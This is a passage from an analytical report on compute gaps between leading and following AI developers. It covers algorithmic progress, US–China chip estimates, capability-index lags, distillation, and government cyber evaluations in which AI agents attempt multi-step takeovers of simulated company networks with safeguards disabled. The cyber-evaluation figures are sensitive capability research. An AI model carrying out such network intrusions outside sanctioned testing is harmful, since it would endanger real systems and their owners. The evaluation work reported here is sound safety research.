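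Post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text, can raise scores while adding little to the recorded compute. The clearest case is reasoning models, which include every model that advanced the index's frontier after October 2024. Training compute also excludes the extra compute these models use for each answer, so Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1. When they included those models, frontier progress depended less on scale.

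Finally, developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about as much as doubling their compute would add. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The test also averages over all models, so it cannot show whether followers tune more than leaders. If they do, the gap on popular benchmarks would understate the true one.

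### Methods that save more at larger scale

The regressions treat a better method as a fixed multiplier: if it halves the compute needed for a small model, it also halves the compute needed for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption. (The group includes all three people who wrote the meek-models paper.)

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper led by Ho, estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, researchers later changed the components of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute on their own. Combined, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, far less than the 21.7 times they got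 by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a leading design for language models before 2017. The Transformer replaced it, and almost all current language models use it. Reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives an estimated 352-fold compute saving from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

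A leader gains more than a follower from such a change. A Transformer trained with C operations matches an LSTM trained with an amount proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39.

If two developers with R = 10 both switch to Transformers, the leader's advantage becomes 10^1.39, or about 24, when measured in the compute that LSTMs would have needed. The follower's reducible loss rises from 1.17 to 1.24 times the leader's.

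This happens only once. After both have switched, the effective ratio stays at 24 however much their compute grows, and the absolute gap in loss shrinks again. Researchers would have to keep finding methods with higher exponents for the effective ratio to keep growing while the physical ratio stays constant. A second improvement of the same proportion would raise the effective ratio to about 84.

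Gundlach and colleagues also find that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and text to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule saves more at larger scale. Their formula gives a saving of about 7-fold for a model previously trained with 10^23 operations and about 18-fold for one trained with 10^24. It is unclear how many developers had followed the older rule.

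The effective ratio also depends on the method used as a baseline. The same two developers have a ratio of 24 in LSTM compute and 10 in Transformer compute. Even without new discoveries, the efficiency of models on the compute frontier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the models get larger, but it doesn't grow when measured against standard Transformers. A claim that the effective ratio is rising therefore means little without a stated baseline.

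The size of these effects at the frontier is uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 requires extrapolating over several powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress since 2012 at 3,360-fold, but the estimate ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold if the difference between the two exponents changes by a quarter in either direction. The effective ratio is less sensitive, ranging from 20 to 31 instead of 24 when the same changes are applied to the Transformer's exponent.

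In the historical data, by contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the scaling exponents changed so little over time that it treated the changes as negligible. However, compute rose over time in its data, so it is hard to tell whether savings grew with scale or with time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the bias towards large scale conclusively established, which is a stronger claim than such small experiments can support. It also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, at R = 10, the follower would reach its limit when algorithms were a tenth as advanced as at the leader's limit.

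### Fast catch-up at a fixed level

Other estimates seem to favour the follower. They measure catch-up efficiency, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, but estimates for individual families range from no fall to 50-fold. When they looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, the yearly fall ranged from twofold to 400-fold depending on the level of capability, with a median of about tenfold.

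Such figures are sensitive to the starting point, because an inefficient first model makes later progress look very fast. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve more than 200 million times.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute the leader uses today could match today's leading model in about 15 months. If it falls tenfold, matching that model would take a year. The follower would need less time if its compute also grew. But the leader can use the same methods to move ahead in the meantime. Fast catch-up to a fixed level therefore shortens the lag, but the gap on the index can still stay constant.

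Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have gained much less from better methods than large ones have. This appears to conflict with Mertens and colleagues, who find the largest compute savings below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compared the loss of different designs on the same text. The models in Mertens and colleagues' data could also benefit from better training text, fine-tuning and distillation from stronger models. The 50-fold figure also compares an early model with the most efficient of many later ones. The average improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year.

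Methods with higher exponents widen the effective ratio, and methods that rely on a stronger teacher narrow it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at the frontier. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether savings depend on scale but had too few frontier models with widely different amounts of compute. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to use compute less efficiently, but the estimate was so imprecise that there may be no relationship.

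## The US–China record of compute and capability gaps

American developers have had more compute than Chinese ones for years, and outsiders have compared the two groups' models since 2023. These comparisons are the closest thing to a real-world test of a fixed compute ratio. But the test's reliability depends on the estimate of the ratio, and published figures imply ratios from about 5 to more than 30 because they are based on different measures.

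### Measuring the ratio

Some estimates count national stocks of chips, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did for 2024. A more recent figure is the ratio of the chips American cloud companies owned by spring 2026 (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*) to China's total supply (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Other estimates compare a year's spending. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* reports one by the bank UBS, and Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports one by Goldman Sachs. Epoch AI has figures for individual companies and models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the compute each country has for training, in a study that ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* summarises in Russian.

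| What is counted | Period | Compute ratio (R) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock of advanced chips | 2024 | 5 | AI Futures Project |
| American clouds' chips against China's whole supply | spring 2026 | 5.7 (3.3–8.9) | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* and ChinaTalk |
| Capital spending of large internet companies | 2026 | 7.5 | Goldman Sachs, in Heffernan |
| Capital spending of large internet companies | 2025 | about 10 | UBS, in Mint |
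| Compute spending, Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined | 2025 | over 10 | Epoch AI |
| Compute for training | 2026 | about 16 | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews |
| Training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 33 | Epoch AI |

The second row divides about 16 million H100-equivalents by 2.8 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.) It may count some chips on both sides, because China's supply includes chips that it rents abroad. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for China. A companion ChinaTalk article with the same title also reached 2.8 million, by adding up the work that Chinese AI services do. This agreement is weak evidence because the total depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The article estimates that the work needs about 558,000 chips, then assumes that only a fifth of China's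 chips are working at any moment. Its plausible range for that share is 10% to 30%, which would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

If a dollar buys less compute in China, spending ratios understate compute ratios. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls have made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Goldman Sachs's spending ratio of 7.5 would then correspond to a compute ratio of about 12, although capital spending also pays for much besides AI chips.

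The ratio of training compute depends heavily on which models one compares. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. But OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's capability index with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, only 4.4 times as many as Qwen3-Max. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched Qwen3-Max's score with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, so GPT-5 used 16 times as many operations as Kimi. All of these compute estimates except Kimi's are speculative.

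80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the Institute for Progress's 16-fold figure as the ratio of all AI computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's count of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China. A stock 16 times as large would be about 74 million, almost four times the total sold worldwide between 2022 and spring 2026. The figure makes more sense as a ratio of compute used for training.

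The compute gap between the leading projects also depends on how each country divides its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China gathered two-thirds of its chips into one national project, it would have 10% of the world total. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the leading American company will have 15–20% in 2026–2027, so the ratio between the two countries' largest projects would be only 1.5 to 2, even with a national ratio of five.

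### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents from data centres abroad, and smugglers supplied a further fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The rest, a little over half, was made in China or imported legally. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with rented compute growing from 1 million to 2.8 million and American-designed chips making up about 65% of the total.

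Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest parts of China's compute supply to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Estimates of how much Chinese companies rent range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Some counts, such as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, leave out both. Given the Institute for Progress's figures for the share of China's compute that is smuggled or rented, leaving it out would raise a US–China compute ratio of five to almost nine.

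Rented chips matter more for advanced models than their share of China's total compute suggests, because they tend to be in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 they made up a fifth of China's compute but a third of what Chinese laboratories could use for frontier training. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

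Counting only the chips China produces itself would give a far larger ratio. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce 43 to 111 times as much AI computing capacity as Huawei in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei's output was 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share below 4% in 2026 and at perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

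TrendForce (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. This forecast seems to contradict the picture above, but a market share covers only one year's purchases inside China. It doesn't measure the size of that market relative to America's, and it excludes chips rented abroad.

### Has the ratio been constant?

The AI Futures Project expected national shares to stay about the same from 2024 through 2027. Spending supports this for the most recent years. Heffernan reports that spending growth in 2026 is about 76% for the large American companies and over 80% for the Chinese ones, which would change the ratio of their spending by only a few percent from 2025. China's stock of compute has also grown fast. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a projection by the research company IDC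 and the server maker Inspur, and the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 implies growth of about 91%.

Other measures show the ratio rising. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between leading American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and the ratio of chip production is growing quickly. "Roughly constant" is still a fair description of national compute stocks and spending, within wide margins of error, but only because China has been able to buy, rent and smuggle American chips. A US rule of November 2026 restricts the renting.

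### The lag on Epoch's index

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The latest estimates are close to that average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months.

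The gap in index points has been less steady. The table compares five Chinese models with the best released American model on the day each came out, using scores published by Epoch AI.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Best American model then | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 1.6 |
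| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |

Between July and December 2025 the gap more than quadrupled, because the best American score rose by 6 points and the best Chinese score by less than 1. Neither country's stock of chips changed comparably over that period. The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI's confidence intervals for the two models in the last row overlap. Five releases in a year are too few to establish whether the gap is constant, and the measured trend depends heavily on which months are compared.

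Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged by four months and 8 points on average. This comparison overlaps with the US–China one because Chinese laboratories make many of the leading open models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but they were released more than eight months apart, which seems inconsistent with a four-month lag. Part of the explanation is that the frontier moves in jumps. No American model scored exactly 151.6, as Kimi K2.6 did. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so the lag was five months, but the frontier had risen another 4 points by the time Kimi K2.6 came out.

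### One pair of models on many scales

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model tested so far and about eight months behind the frontier. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI's method resembles the one behind Epoch's index, but it estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted capability to a scale like chess ratings, on which 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times (3^2.3) DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

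| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |
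| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |
| All tests, on the rating scale | 1,260 | 800 | 460 | 12.5 |

The gap in points is smaller on GPQA Diamond than on SWE-bench Verified, but the ratio of odds is larger, because each point is harder to gain near 100%. No single test in the table shows a ratio near 12.5. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and averaging over them can lower the ratio. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of tasks that the follower solves 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. A leader with 12.5 times the odds on every task solves them 40%, 93% and 99.6% of the time. The averages are 50% and 77%, which give a ratio of odds of only 3.4.

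DeepSeek's own report shows a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The formula for the lag predicts the same number of months on every metric, but it assumes that leader and follower turn compute into each ability equally well. Real developers differ in this, so the choice of tests can change the lag as well as the gap in points.

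CAISI's figure is the more credible of the two for overall capability. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use non-public tasks, so developers have had little chance to train on them. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly.

CAISI's eight-month estimate may be right, but the method behind it leaves room for doubt. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and in the nine-benchmark suite for DeepSeek V4, two of these areas contain only one test each, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. Each of these tests therefore counts as much as three mathematics contests combined. The average gap between the two models is 20 percentage points with this weighting, but would be 14 if all nine tests counted equally. A different and equally reasonable weighting could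 also change the eight-month estimate. DeepSeek's cybersecurity score is partly a statistical estimate from a subset of tasks, and a cap on the text each agent could process may have affected some models more than others. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls.

How competitive DeepSeek looks depends on the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 800, roughly level with the 749 scored by GPT-5.4 mini, a small budget model that OpenAI released about a month earlier. The error margins of the two scores overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks.

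### Votes, indexes and Kimi K3

Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, MeriTalk reports. This widely quoted figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Heffernan gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464.

The percentage has no clear meaning, because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change the predictions for any vote, but it would reduce the gap to 1.6%. If Arena's ratings follow the standard Elo formula, a 39-point gap means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 5 points, the figure was just under 51%. So this metric, which people often cite as evidence of convergence, shows a wider gap in 2026 than a year earlier.

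Votes are also a coarse measure of capability. Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time as well. Both models can answer most questions people ask a chatbot well, so votes can miss differences that matter on harder work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked highly on public leaderboards. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British government assessment found it significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

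Tom's Hardware reports that by November 2026 the leading American model on Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, so the 18-point gap is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

### How much of the lag compute explains

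A steady compute ratio is the simplest explanation for a steady lag, and Epoch AI weakly favours it. Under the formula T = ln R / ln g, the lag T stays constant if the compute ratio R and the yearly growth of effective compute g both stay constant. The formula also predicts the length of the lag, but uncertainty about R makes that prediction uncertain.

Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress concluded from Epoch's index that a 16-fold lead in training compute would imply a lag of about 13 months. Adversarial distillation, meaning unauthorised training on American models' outputs, closes about half of that lag, leaving the observed six and a half months. A 16-fold lead equals 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is close to the 14-fold growth that follows from Gundlach and colleagues' figures.

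Cutting the lag in half is a larger change than it sounds. Since the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, half the lag means the square root of the ratio:

ln(R_eff) = ½ × ln 16, so R_eff = √16 = 4.

Distillation would therefore effectively quadruple the Chinese laboratories' training compute, from a sixteenth of their rivals' to a quarter. This agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times".

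If the true compute ratio is lower, less distillation is needed to explain the seven-month lag. The table applies 14-fold yearly growth to several of the estimates above, so a seven-month lag corresponds to an effective ratio of 4.7 in every row. The last column shows how much extra compute efficiency the followers would need to be only seven months behind.

| Compute ratio | Predicted lag | Efficiency gain needed for a seven-month lag |
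|---|---|---|
| 5 (national stocks) | 7.3 months | 1.1-fold |
| 10 (spending) | 10.5 months | 2.1-fold |
| 16 (training compute) | 12.6 months | 3.4-fold |
| 33 (training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max) | 15.9 months | 7.1-fold |

At a compute ratio of five, the observed lag can be explained with almost no contribution from distillation. At a ratio of 16, distillation or something else must provide most of the effect that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. The result also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew only fivefold a year, explaining the lag would require a twofold efficiency gain even at a ratio of five.

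As Heffernan reports the estimate, the institute seems to attribute the whole difference between the predicted and observed lag to distillation. If so, the estimate would also count the effects of any other advantage the followers have, or of any overestimate of the compute ratio, as distillation.

The ratio can also be converted into a lag without dividing the credit this way. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models' training compute with their scores on Artificial Analysis's index. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by one method of averaging and about 60-fold by another. If Chinese compute also grows 1.9-fold a year, a 16-fold compute disadvantage takes between seven and ten months to overcome. The observed lag falls just outside that range, but the fall in required compute already includes whatever later developers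 gained by distilling earlier models, so this method cannot settle how to divide the credit.

### Copying, distillation and withheld models

Followers can copy methods as well as outputs. Epoch AI gives two examples of how quickly this can happen. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

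Copying cannot easily explain why the lag is shorter than the compute ratio predicts, because the formula already assumes that both sides have the same methods at the same time. A follower that had to work out a method and then spend three months on a new training run would be further behind than the formula predicts. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their techniques, so copying works in both directions. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if copying gave them finished recipes.

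An advantage in research could shorten China's lag. Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, argued that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so much and Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. Epoch AI agrees that these laboratories have innovated but doubts that innovation favours the side with less compute. It notes that most of the major advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, and that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, adjusted for purchasing power.

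The evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models comes mainly from the American companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party services to hide their access. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. China has rejected such accusations. CNAS (2026) explains that distillation is also an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some sell tools for it.

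How much distillation helps is less certain than whether it happens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. It cites Olmo 3 as an upper bound on the savings. Olmo 3's developers used distillation among other methods, and the model beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. But the gains are smaller for small models and broad tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 84% on MATH, against R1's 97%, but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, against 72%. A follower also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build reasoning ability across many kinds of task.

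CAISI's results fit this pattern, since DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known tests but fell far behind on unfamiliar ones. However, tuning a model to popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so these results can't establish how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's performance.

Autumn 2026 could have provided a better test of distillation's effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and that American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. If distillation halves the predicted lag, effective defences should eventually raise the lag from about six and a half months to about 13. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months. But the United States tightened its chip controls within weeks of these changes, so a longer lag in 2027 will not by itself show which measure caused it.

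All these lags compare released models, but the best American model may be unreleased. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to o3's score on Epoch's index in December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release but more than 11 months after its announcement. OpenAI may have changed the model between announcement and release. A constant delay before release makes the lag look shorter every year but doesn't affect its trend. If American companies begin to hold back their strongest models for longer, the measured lag could shrink while the real one stays the same or grows. Holding models back would also prevent followers from learning from their outputs.

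### What Chinese laboratory leaders report

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". The gap on Epoch's index had indeed widened over the preceding half-year, from under 2 points to about 7. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times. Musk's date implied a lag of at least seven months, about the historical average, so Tang was predicting a somewhat shorter lag than usual.

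At the January conference, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. According to Mint, he explained that American companies devote huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation of models, while serving customers takes most of Alibaba's. This could make the ratio of research compute larger than the ratio of total compute. For example, if a leader with 10 units of compute uses 5 to serve customers and a follower with 1 unit uses 0.7, the leader has about 17 times as much left for research.

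These speakers run companies that need investors, chips and government support, so their remarks are not neutral. Admitting that a lack of chips is holding a company back can help it get more, and expressing confidence helps it raise money. Tang spoke of a widening gap in the same month that Zhipu sold shares to the public. His remark is more believable because it went against his company's immediate interest.

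By late 2026, other executives were describing compute shortages. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that its shortage could worsen over the next two years. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as well. These executives are describing a compute ratio that is about to grow, so a widening capability gap in 2027 would be weak evidence about what happens at a constant ratio.

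## Tests of real tasks where a small deficit changes the outcome

How much a seven-month lag on a capability index limits the follower depends on the task. A translator with a slightly weaker model works slightly more slowly, but an intruder with one may get most of the way through a computer network and still fail to take control of it. Several groups have tested such outcomes directly, by giving models a long attack to carry out or giving people models to work with.

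### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An AI agent starts inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

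Going from no completed attacks to six in ten looks like a sudden jump, while going from 16 steps to 22 looks gradual. The earlier rule for independent steps can connect the two: an agent with error rate ε per step finishes with probability (1 − ε)^32. The average number of steps it completes is

(1 − ε) × (1 − (1 − ε)^32) / ε.

The table uses this formula to work backwards from the average to the risk per step. The figures for Kimi K3 and the leading American models of July 2026 come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

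| Model | Average steps | Implied risk per step | Implied chance of finishing | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 4.7% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4.2% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 2.4% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 0.7% | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, the risk per step halved and the chance of finishing doubled. We don't need a sudden new ability to explain this. In every row, however, models finished less often than the formula predicts. Ten attempts are too few to draw conclusions from any one row, but the consistent shortfall suggests that some later steps are harder than average, which makes the threshold sharper. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance, since two models with the same true success rate would differ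 by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, also points to smooth progress. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute and showed no plateau. A model that stops just short of the end of an attack might therefore finish with a larger token budget.

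But the underlying progress was also unusually fast. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster one. A single threshold at the end of one attack can't explain these results, because the horizon is estimated from many tasks of different lengths. The test was also close to the limit of what it can measure, since both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

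More training compute is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The implied risk per step fell nearly sevenfold between Opus 4.6, released in February, and the leading models of July. If errors fell only as fast as reducible loss, with the exponent of 0.155 used earlier, that drop would have required about 200,000 times as much training compute. Better training methods probably contributed far more, so a developer's methods can matter more on this test than a tenfold compute ratio.

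### A short lag can separate success from failure

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. CAISI found a consistent ranking on its own cyber benchmark, where Opus 4.6 scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek.

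The lag was longer on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it came out. AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to results from simulated networks because it has few such networks. It is also unclear from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

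AISI matched these models with American ones released before Mythos Preview, so its estimate does not show how quickly followers can repeat the advances of April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, gives an early indication. It averaged one step more than Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, and it first completed the attack about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Kimi K3 was only months behind by either measure, but it finished one attempt in ten, while the leading American models finished six or seven.

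A follower can partly make up for low reliability with more attempts. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 22 attempts with a model that succeeds one time in ten, but only three with a model that succeeds six times in ten. This assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders.

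More attempts help less if the weaker model lacks an ability. The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it didn't achieve the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. This stricter measure matters to an attacker who wants control of the target, although strict scoring can exaggerate a jump in ability, as in the arithmetic experiments. UK AISI and CAISI describe their assessment as preliminary, and they tested the American models without the public versions' safeguards.

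The models differed most sharply on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A few months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The pass-or-fail results do not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to taking control of Zero Energy.

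The two successful models still differed in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If defenders usually found intruders within a day, only the faster model would normally finish in time. So a gap that no longer affects success on an undefended network could still determine whether an attack on a defended one succeeds.

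AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections. The network was small and had no cloud services, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than intended. These conditions make Zero Energy a poor guide to how often real attacks would succeed. They affect the comparison between models less, because all the models faced the same network.

### Productivity rises smoothly, until people limit it

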